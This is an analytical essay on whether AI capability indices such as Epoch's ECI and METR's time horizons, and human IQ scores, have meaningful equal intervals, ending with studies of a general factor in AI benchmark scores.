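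An earlier Epoch analysis by Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. Epoch fits all benchmark results together, so a model's score can shift when new results are added, even if its own results stay the same. Scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Lee put Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it on software engineering.

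Epoch AI says a single ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with others, but it considers the scale linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI. Hong (2026) gives a reason for this caution in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Both models were at the top of the index, but neither met Epoch's standard for an employee when Epoch tried them on its own work.

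People's impressions do not always match the scale either. When Ho and colleagues included older models, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored about 1.0 above GPT-4, yet many people found the first jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made progress feel more gradual, or that the figures for early models are unreliable. Lewis thinks there was never reason to expect the units to match how impressed people feel. Public reactions are too vague to refute the index, but they do not confirm that its intervals are equal.

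### How the choice of curve changes the gaps

The equal intervals come from the S-shaped curve. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* explains that the simplest starting assumption was that scores rise in proportion to capability. Since scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, the straight line has to bend at both ends. Linearity in the middle of the range was therefore an assumption of the model, not a result of fitting it to data.

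The table below shows the capabilities of four models, calculated from their different scores on one benchmark with three link functions. These are the ECI's logistic curve, a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, and the Cauchy curve, which has long tails, so the last few percentage points take much more capability to gain. In each column, the first model is at 0 and the second at 1.

| Score | Logistic curve | Straight line | Long-tailed curve |
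|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 95% | 3 | 2.0 | 7.5 |

The models are in the same order in every column. Progress looks steady on the logistic curve, slows down on the straight line, and speeds up on the long-tailed curve.

With enough data, researchers can sometimes tell which curve is better. Chess organisations replaced one curve with another because weaker players were beating stronger ones more often than the first curve predicted. The evidence from AI benchmarks is less clear. Ho and colleagues found that the logistic curve and the straight line predicted scores about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation respectively.

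Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the index. Another reasonable curve might change the gap between two neighbouring models, but capability would still appear to rise steadily over the years. To demonstrate this, Lewis replaced the ECI values with the models' ranks and found that the two correlated at about 0.97. That result shows that a high correlation proves little about intervals, since ranks contain no information about distance.

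### Rasch scales, Mokken scales and changing benchmarks

Lewis's main argument is that nobody can currently get equal intervals and a measure of general capability at the same time. If developers built a set of benchmarks with identical slopes, so that Rasch's model fitted, a gain of one unit would multiply a model's odds of success by the same amount on every benchmark. But the unit would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which could still have a nonlinear relation to capability. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first pupil's odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times the second's, but few people would conclude that the first is 2.25 times as good at maths.

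At the other extreme, Mokken scales assume only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises, and they let each benchmark have its own curve. This assumption is much safer for benchmarks as different as chess puzzles and science questions. But any stretching of the scale that keeps the models in the same order fits the data equally well, so the distances between models mean nothing.

Lewis calls Rasch's model "the right ruler for the wrong thing". A Mokken scale can be applied to the right thing, but it gives ranks without units of ability. The ECI falls between the two. It lets slopes vary, so a unit of capability affects the odds of success differently on different benchmarks, but it still measures success on benchmarks.

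Success on a test can define ability well enough when the test is the activity itself. Chess ratings work well because being good at chess is almost the same as winning games. The Elo formula is Rasch's model with an opponent in place of a question. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64%, whatever the opponent's rating, with a draw counting as half a win. Even in chess, the odds of winning are not quite the same as skill. The best chess programs never lose to people, partly because they avoid blunders, but few would call them infinitely better at the game.

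Football is more like general capability. Running speed has perfect units and contributes to footballing ability, but someone who runs twice as fast is not twice as good a footballer.

A further difficulty is that designers keep producing harder benchmarks, because they want to separate current models and those they expect soon. Suppose the best model scores 27% on a new benchmark every January, and its successor scores 88% on it a year later. If every benchmark has a slope of 1, progress is a steady 3 units a year. But with the same scores, progress could be slowing if each benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last, or accelerating if each covers a wider range.

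The ECI tries to correct for this by estimating each benchmark's slope. When several models take both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores will be further apart on the narrower one. The correction depends on every benchmark's curve having the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts this assumption, and the ECI has little data. A human ability test may have hundreds of questions answered by thousands of people, while the ECI has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have taken only a minority of the benchmarks. School researchers have more data when they link tests for different ages, but whether they find that pupils' progress speeds up or slows down still depends on their method.

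### Time horizons

Some measures have natural units and do not need a link function to supply them. Reaction time, for example, is measured in seconds, but halving a person's reaction time does not make them twice as intelligent. Similarly, a company can double an AI model's speed by running it on more hardware, but this does not double its intelligence. Developers can also measure precisely how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, but halving its errors need not double what it can do.

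METR's time horizon seems more promising because it uses the length of real tasks. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is nearly the same as the ECI's, with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty directly, by timing people.

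An example shows why the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the raw score. Suppose a test has 100 tasks ranging from one second to about 36 hours, with six tasks in each doubling of length. A model that can do everything up to an hour must solve six more tasks to reach two hours, and another six to reach four, so every six points double the horizon. Lewis finds about the same rate in METR's data. Someone who scores 70% on METR's tasks has a horizon about ten times as long as someone who scores 50%, but most people would hesitate to call the first person a ten times better programmer.

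The choice of scale matters most for the newest models. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the upgrade added 426 minutes, more than all earlier AI progress combined. On the logarithmic scale, the upgrade was 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight to get from one minute to 293.

The estimates for these two models are uncertain, and the jump is smaller for tasks they complete 80% of the time. But any quantity that doubles every six months will grow more in the latest seven months than in all the time before. Measured the same way, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Lewis takes these results as a sign that capability is not proportional to the time horizon. Adding a constant or changing the units would not solve the problem, because the relative sizes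 of the steps would stay the same.

Lewis suggests that the exponential growth may come from how people's working times vary. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, a model that improves steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon. Studies of human response times support this, since times on both simple reactions and longer tests tend to spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale. METR also found that its own engineers completed some tasks from its code about ten times faster than the people it had hired to set the standard, so the length of a "two-hour task" depends on who does it.

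Lewis takes seriously the idea that a model that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful, but finds that the evidence does not fit it well. One could argue for the idea on the grounds that time is what matters in practice, because employers pay for labour by the hour. However, while horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a gain of about 20%.

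According to Lewis, METR has warned repeatedly that success on its fairly tidy tasks does not translate directly into success at other work. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day's work. Lewis further objects that many people who accept this warning still conclude that AI capability is growing exponentially, a conclusion that requires the horizon to be proportional to capability.

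The same progress looks steady on the ECI and explosive when measured by time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relates ECI capability to the logarithm of the horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85. In their original units, a typical year's gain of 0.55 multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. If that still held, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would mean tasks about 28 times as long.

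A commenter on Lewis's essay objected that the two measures express the same thing in different units, so linear progress on one is exponential progress on the other. Lewis agrees, and says so in the essay. Choosing between the measures is the same choice as the one between the two forms of Rasch's model. Neither graph can therefore show whether capability "really" grows linearly or exponentially.

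### The acceleration of 2024

Both measures show a change of pace, which might seem to be safer evidence. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch considers this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. It notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

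Ho and colleagues had found a similar acceleration, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They also tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They therefore recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations, which need to be checked against other evidence. METR's results could provide that evidence if they do not have the same distortion.

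From 2024 on, developers released many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at. Lewis thinks this may have tilted the general scale towards those skills, making the new models appear to pull ahead faster. In Epoch's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, as Lewis would expect. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallower slope, showed no acceleration.

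METR's task set similarly joins short tasks to long ones. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Longer projects separate models more sharply because errors add up. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step project in 36% of attempts, while a model with 99% accuracy per step completes it in 82%. Scores began to rise faster once they reached about 25%, just as models were moving from the short tasks to the long ones.

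This mixture can also make a model's estimated horizon fall when the model does better, which should not happen with a measure of capability. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Lewis calls the case for an artefact far from conclusive. Steeper slopes alone do not prove it, because the ECI estimates slopes to correct for them. Older benchmarks may also look less sharp only because they are too easy for most of the models in the data. Lewis did not refit the index to earlier and later benchmarks separately, reasoning that there would be too little data to learn much. The acceleration may well be real, but the agreement between the two measures supports it less than it seems to.

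### What thermometers needed

Another commenter wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with Lewis. If so, the disagreement is mainly with people who read more into the graphs than their makers do. Another reply was that capability has no definite size until someone chooses a technology and decides how much each result is worth. That would explain why no amount of test data determines the scale.

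The history of temperature gives some reason for hope. Early thermometers had the same problem, because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently with heat. Two thermometers that gave the same reading at the freezing and boiling points of water could give different readings in between, and nobody had a true thermometer to check them against. Lewis cites Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature*, which describes how scientists used rough instruments to improve their theories, then used the theories to build better instruments. Thermodynamics eventually gave them a scale that did not depend on any particular substance.

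A commenter replied that even the kelvin scale is partly a choice. One could count the step from 10 to 100 kelvins as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000, and to someone who builds quantum computers, one degree near absolute zero matters far more than one degree at room temperature. That is true, but kelvins appear in simple laws about engines and gases, which is a good reason to prefer them. Nobody has yet found a unit of intelligence that appears in similarly simple laws about what people or machines can do.

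AI researchers have some advantages in looking for a scale of ability, because they can reset a model, test it as often as they like, and remove parts of it to see what changes. But they have nothing like the freezing and boiling points of water to fix the scale, and their measures differ much more than the early thermometers did. Mercury and alcohol both expand almost linearly as they warm, whereas the ECI rises linearly over time and the time horizon rises exponentially.

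Even without such a unit, people can compare gaps that differ greatly in size. Lewis's example is democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States, although nobody can say how many times larger. Similarly, people can reasonably reject a scale on which the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is larger than all earlier progress in AI. The steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 are too close in size to rank this way.

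## How differences in test scores relate to achievement

Intelligence test scores help predict how well people do at school and at work. The correlation between IQ and income, for example, averages about 0.40. Even a correlation of 0.30 between a test and job performance would mean that about 67% of people in the top fifth of test scores do better than the average worker, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. But a correlation is a single figure for the whole range of scores, so it does not show whether going from 130 to 145 brings as much extra achievement as going from 100 to 115.

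### Three possible shapes

The relation could be a straight line, level off above some threshold, or become steeper at the top. The table gives an imaginary example of each, with average yearly earnings in thousands of euros.

| IQ | Straight line | Threshold at 120 | Steepening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 115 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 130 | 50 | 43 | 53 |
| 145 | 60 | 43 | 71 |

The columns are identical up to 115, and 84% of people score below that. Only about 2% score above 130, so researchers need very large samples, or samples of unusually able people, to tell the shapes apart.

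The shape of the graph also depends on the units. In the last column, every 15 points raise earnings by a third, so a graph of the logarithm of earnings, which economists often use, would be a straight line. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found a coefficient of about 0.2 for the log earnings of Swedish men, so each standard deviation of ability went with about 22% higher earnings. That relationship is a straight line in logarithms but curves gently upward in euros. Changing the scale of the test scores could also change the shape, since IQ points are equal steps only by convention.

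### Workers and whole populations

Coward and Sackett (1990), in *Linearity of Ability–Performance Relationships*, used 174 studies to test whether the relationship between workers' scores on a US government aptitude test and their job performance was curved. A curve fit the data significantly better than a straight line only about as often as expected by chance. This is good evidence that performance rises roughly linearly with test scores among ordinary workers. But a study of 200 typical adults would include only about five people with IQs above 130, so it could easily miss a curve at the top of the range.

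*Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* (Arneson, Sackett and Beatty, 2011) analyzes four large data sets. Performance rose with ability throughout the range in all four, and the relationship was usually stronger at the top than at the bottom.

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested the popular belief that extra ability stops helping, or even does harm, above an IQ of 100 or 120. It used four representative studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Higher scores in youth went with better results on most measures of work, education, health and social life. On average, a curve explained only 0.1% more of the variation in results than a straight line did, and the paper found no threshold.

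The small average gain from fitting a curve instead of a straight line is strong evidence against a plateau starting at an IQ of 100, but weak evidence against one starting above 130. Suppose an outcome correlates 0.3 with IQ overall and stops rising completely at some score. If it stops at 100, a model with the right bend explains about 3.3% more of the variation than a straight line does. If it stops at 120, the gain is about 0.3%, and at 130 it is only 0.05%, because so few people score higher.

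### Differences within the top 1%

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth provides better evidence about very high scores. Since the early 1970s, its researchers have used the SAT, a college entrance test, to find exceptionally able 12- and 13-year-olds. Children who would all get full marks on a test for their own age get widely different scores on the SAT. The researchers have followed the children they identified for decades.

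*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) divides over 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13 and compares their achievements more than 25 years later. In the top quarter, 13.2% had a patent and 10.5% had an income in the top 5% nationally. In the bottom quarter, both figures were 4.8%. About 1% of the general population has a patent.

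Better education does not fully explain these differences. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) followed 1,586 people in the top 1% of ability. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher SAT maths scores at age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

These results are hard to reconcile with a threshold at or near 120. Because they compare only two groups, they show the direction of the relationship but not whether it is straight or steepening. Patent rates in even more selective groups do not settle that question. Of 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in maths or verbal reasoning, 15% had a patent, as did 9% of a similar group of 259 from Duke University's talent programme. These rates are close to the 13.2% in the top quarter of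 the larger sample. But some of these people had qualified through their verbal scores, and Lubinski and Benbow found that future inventors tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability.

A reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* relays the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of participants in one of the project's studies had taken some form of accelerated education. Their careers therefore do not show what such children would achieve without it. Acceleration could also explain some of the differences within the group if the highest scorers received more of it.

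### How samples and tests can change the shape

Employers and universities turn away many people with low scores, so a study of employees or students covers only part of the range. Psychologists call this range restriction, and it can make a linear relationship seem to level off above a certain score. Suppose ability and performance correlate at 0.50 in the whole population. Among people with IQs above 115, the correlation is about 0.25, and above 130 it is about 0.19. An extra IQ point still brings the same average gain in performance. The correlation falls because ability varies less in these groups, while luck, effort and other influences vary as much as before.

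Researchers can correct for range restriction if they know how much selection has narrowed the range of scores, but they often have to estimate this. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter estimated the correlation between cognitive tests and job performance at 0.51. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that such corrections had often been too large, and they lowered the estimate to 0.31.

Selection can also flatten the line relating test scores to job performance. If a firm hires people who have either a high test score or an outstanding work record, all its low scorers will have outstanding records. They may do as well as the high scorers, even though test scores predict performance among all applicants.

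A test has a ceiling if it is so easy that the best test-takers all get the top score. If the top score is 130, the people who get it have an average ability of about 136. If achievement rises in a straight line with ability, they will achieve more than the line predicts for a score of 130, so a graph of average achievement at each score will turn upwards at its last point. A graph of average scores at each level of achievement will instead flatten at the top, because even the highest achievers cannot score above 130.

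Measures of achievement can have ceilings as well. If nearly every student with an IQ above 120 gets an A, grades will show a threshold there regardless of what those students later achieve. Lubinski and Benbow blame badly designed studies for the belief in a threshold. They argue that detecting differences within the top 1% requires a hard enough test, a large sample, several rare or open-ended outcomes, and enough years for people to develop expertise.

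### Top earners in the Nordic countries

Some of the best evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take an ability test for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the test results of about 59,000 men with their later wages. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages, who earned half as much according to Linköping University (2023).

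The Swedish test has only nine grades, and Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) notes that about 15% of the men were in the top two, so the test may have a ceiling. But Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found no plateau in Finland, where the army also used nine grades, and using a much finer score made little difference to the results. Finnish men in the top 1% of earners had an average test score at the 80th percentile, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and the 60th for men at the 80th. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reports that Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied Finland and Norway, with more than 350,000 men in each country, and found a very similar pattern in both, with the steepest rise at the top.

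Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. One suggestion was that the countries separate earnings from capital income differently, which would matter most for the rich. In Sweden, capital income is more strongly related to ability than earnings are. Bastani and colleagues found that among men with any capital income, one standard deviation more ability went with about 80% more of it (a coefficient of almost 0.6). A study of wages alone may therefore miss part of what able people gain financially.

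Extra ability could keep raising people's earnings even if the Swedish plateau is real. Keuschnigg and colleagues looked at how able people are at each level of pay, while the threshold hypothesis is about how much people achieve at each level of ability. Ability can level off at high pay even when pay keeps rising with ability, as in this imaginary population where everyone earns €30,000, €60,000 or €120,000.

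| Ability | People | Number who earn €60,000 | Number who earn €120,000 | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 | 500 | 50 | €32,000 |
| High | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | €38,000 |
| Very high | 100 | 30 | 3 | €42,000 |

People who earn €120,000 are no more able on average than people who earn €60,000, because both groups contain the same mix of abilities. Yet average earnings rise with ability, and someone of very high ability is six times as likely as someone of ordinary ability to earn €120,000. Most top earners have ordinary ability because there are so many more people of ordinary ability.

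Luck that builds on itself can produce an even stronger effect. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which simulated people attempt a series of tasks. If each attempt depends only on skill, the number of successes is a good guide to skill. But if every success makes the next one much more likely, the most successful people are on average less skilled than the moderately successful. Many of those at the top have middling skill and were lucky early on.

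### Why a few people achieve so much

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, examined the output of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. They used measures such as publications, award nominations and election wins. In nearly all the samples, a power law fitted the distribution of output better than a bell curve did. Most people produced little, while a few produced many times the average.

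Critics argued that the choice of people and measures had created much of this skew. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) noted that counts of rare successes, such as award nominations for actors, will be skewed even if performance is not, because most actors never receive one. Many of the samples also included only people who had already succeeded, and the upper end of a bell curve looks skewed when the rest is missing. The researchers in the samples, for instance, had all published in a leading journal. Beck and colleagues found distributions much closer to a bell curve when the measures covered the full range of workers and of performance. In 2017 Aguinis himself, with Harry Joo and Kyle Bradley, compared more kinds of curve and found that about three-quarters of their data sets had a thinner tail than a pure power law. Output is often skewed, but less extremely and less universally than the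 2012 paper suggested.

Output can be skewed even if ability is not. In 1957 the physicist William Shockley suggested that publishing research requires eight things, including choosing a good problem, working on it, writing up the results and responding well to criticism. If output is proportional to their product, a scientist who is 50% better at all eight will produce about 26 times as much (1.5⁸). An ability that improved each of them by 10% would more than double output.

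Competition and all-or-nothing tasks can have similar effects. The table shows four people's chances of solving an easy problem, solving a hard one, and finishing in the top 1% of a contest in which ability and luck count equally. The chances for the problems come from Rasch's formula.

| Ability (standard deviations above average) | Solves easy problem | Solves hard problem | Finishes in top 1% |
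|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 88% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 95% | 4.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 39% |

All three columns show the same people, with the same gaps between their abilities. The easy problem produces something like a threshold, since most people can already solve it. The hard problem and the contest produce curves that get steeper as ability rises. A mathematician who finds nine of the ten steps in a proof has not proved the theorem, and a candidate who comes a close second does not get the job.

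### Different outcomes, different curves

When Terviö sorted Finnish men by test score, their average earnings rank rose almost linearly from the 15th to the 90th percentile of scores. Their earnings in euros curved upward more noticeably at the top, because pay gaps between neighbouring ranks are larger there. Inventors were even more concentrated among high scorers. About 7% of men with the highest score in visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

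Other results show a curve in the opposite direction. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* cites a Swedish analysis in which earnings rose fastest with ability among the lowest scorers and at similar rates everywhere else. The strength of the relationship can also depend on how achievement is measured. Vinchur and colleagues (1998) found that salespeople's cognitive ability correlated at 0.40 with their supervisors' ratings but only 0.04 with their sales.

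Different outcomes suggest different relationships between IQ scores and "real intelligence." Data on inventors alone would suggest that real intelligence rises much faster than scores among the most able people. Earnings ranks would suggest that the scores are about right, and Swedish wages would suggest that they exaggerate differences among all but the lowest scorers. If the test itself stretched or compressed differences in intelligence, it would distort the graph of every outcome at the same scores. Researchers would have to find such a shared bend, and rule out other causes such as ceilings and prizes for the winner, before they could treat a curve as evidence of a hidden quantity behind the test.

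## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have also looked for a hidden quantity behind the test scores of AI models. They use Spearman's method, with models in place of schoolchildren and benchmarks in place of school subjects. They find a positive manifold, meaning that scores on different benchmarks are positively correlated, and the correlations are often stronger than in people. The cause is harder to identify, because a collection of AI models is not a sample in the way that a group of pupils is.

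### How models differ from human test-takers

Developers build each new model to beat the last one. Recent models are therefore better than early ones at nearly everything, as Krakauer points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). This alone can produce a high correlation between unrelated skills.

Suppose models come in three generations, which score 40, 60 and 80 on average on both a law test and a coding test. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10, and skill at law is unrelated to skill at coding. The gaps between generations add 267 to both the variance of each test and the covariance between them. The differences within generations add 100 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation across all the models is therefore 267 / 367, or about 0.73, although it is zero within each generation.

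Models also learn from overlapping internet text, which may give them similar strengths. Developers work to do well on popular benchmarks, which rarely happens with intelligence tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Models also have a known size, usually given as the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), which predicts performance on most tasks. People have no comparable design setting.

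### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt, using the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, but the researchers concluded that three factors described the scores better than one. They named these comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together the three factors explained 82% of the differences between models. Two of the researchers, Han Hao and Andrew Conway, also work on process overlap theory.

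Larger models tended to do better on all three factors. Models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions and answer questions, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). This would be odd if both scores reflected a single ability.

The sample was too small to establish how many abilities there are. Three factors and 27 tasks require 81 loadings, and the researchers estimated them from 29 models, nine of which were versions of GPT-3. The three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where psychologists usually want at least 0.90.

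In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed closely related ones, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, above the usual 40 to 50% in people.

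Part of the difference comes from better measurement. People get tired and distracted, so psychologists keep tests short, but a model can answer thousands of questions. Ilić and Gignac estimate a typical reliability of 0.97 for their tests and perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 for human subtests in practice. With Spearman's correction for measurement error, the average correlation would be about 0.6 in people and 0.75 in models, so nearly half the gap disappears. The models' tests were also more alike than those in a good intelligence battery. None involved shapes or space, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more.

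Ilić and Gignac expected four group factors, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities. The four-factor model gave negative variances, which are impossible. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor, one group factor for reading and knowledge, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. This model fitted well, but Kan and colleagues' simulations show that a bifactor model can also fit scores from a network that contains no general factor.

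They called their factor "artificial general ability" and wrote that it "remains to be determined" whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise that a model has acquired in training. Krakauer, however, describes them as having decided on achievement. Chollet has a similar doubt about skill that comes from training data.

### What the percentages mean

Later studies gave the leading factor anywhere from half the variance to more than nine-tenths. Much of that spread comes from differences in method.

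Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. Unlike factor analysis, it does not separate variation that benchmarks share from variation specific to each one.

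The first component captured about half the variance and gave all the main benchmarks similar positive weights. Models scored high on the second if they were good at office work and operating a computer but worse at video, images and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

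Parallel analysis tests whether such a component could be a fluke by comparing how large it is with how large the components are in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks. Claudiness was borderline on this test. Epoch also filled many gaps in its table with estimates based on the five most similar models, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Two studies appear to agree closely on a higher figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and found that the first factor accounted for 74.5%. Of the leaderboard's 421 eligible combinations of a model and a reasoning setting, only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

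The two figures are shares of different totals. Haznitrama and colleagues used all the variance, while Zhu used only the variance that benchmarks share. Suppose one factor explains 60% of all the variance, two smaller factors explain another 20%, and the last 20% is error or specific to single benchmarks. The first factor then explains 60% of the total variance but 75% of the shared variance.

The number of benchmarks matters too. If *p* benchmarks all correlate at *r*, the first principal component's share of the variance is:

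share = *r* + (1 − *r*) / *p*

With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 62.5% for four benchmarks and 54% for twelve. With four uncorrelated benchmarks, it is still 25%. A high share from only a few benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence for a general factor than it seems.

The number of factors found in benchmark scores depends on the rule used to count them. Zhu kept only one factor after using parallel analysis, as did Haznitrama and colleagues. But Zhu cites a study by Maimon and colleagues that used looser rules and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

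Zhu tested whether one number per model is enough by predicting scores on four "economic" benchmarks from scores on eleven others. The economic benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. A model's average on the other eleven explained 77% of the variation in these scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would explain, and three factors also predicted most of the other benchmarks better. However, the improvement appeared only with linear prediction methods. The single average did better than three factors with methods based on decision trees, though these predicted less accurately overall. One number per model therefore carries most of the information on such a leaderboard, but probably not all.

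### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that general ability in AI rose and then began to break up. The analysis groups 39 models from 2019 to 2025 by period. The table shows the results for four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models with all four scores | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
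| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the laboratories all began by building larger models and training them on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Later they specialised, and some trained models to reason at length before answering. The explanation is plausible, but the samples are tiny. For a single pair of benchmarks, chance could easily account for the difference between a correlation of 0.90 among eight models and one of 0.73 among seven.

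The last row is even weaker evidence. Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks. In one of every twenty shuffles, the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance, and this would happen more often with four models. Krakauer accepts that the data from this period cannot confirm a second factor.

Ceiling effects could also lower the correlations. A benchmark no longer separates models well once nearly all of them score above 90%, and several older benchmarks reached that point during these years. The small differences that remain are mostly luck and quirks of particular questions. Correlations would then weaken for the same reason that test scores predict performance less well among people an employer has already selected. Zhu's leaderboard, with newer and harder benchmarks, still had a first component of 79%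 in July 2026, although it mixed models of different ages.

Krakauer also removed the first component, after which seven of the ten correlations among five benchmarks were negative. Krakauer took this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but most of the result follows from arithmetic. The benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the first component was much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The five remainders must add up to zero, so a model above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

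Within the remainders, competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with coding. Models may therefore have narrower abilities beneath the general factor, as people do, though 19 models is a small sample for identifying them.

### Model size and release date

Kearns makes a different criticism, that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for model size. The thesis uses 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes spotting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. The logarithm of model size accounted for about 47% of the variation in that factor.

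As a remedy, Kearns built size into the model:

capability = *w* × log(size) + remainder

Each capability has its own weight *w*, and the remainder covers everything else that makes one model better than another of the same size. Kearns also replaced the usual straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, except that it starts at the score a model would get by guessing, such as 50% on two-option questions.

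The dominant factor then split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. One covered simple tasks such as counting objects and reading tables. Another covered sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes, and the smallest covered problems that require keeping track of many steps. The three factors appeared in that order as models grew larger. Kearns concluded that the original general factor was "illusory".

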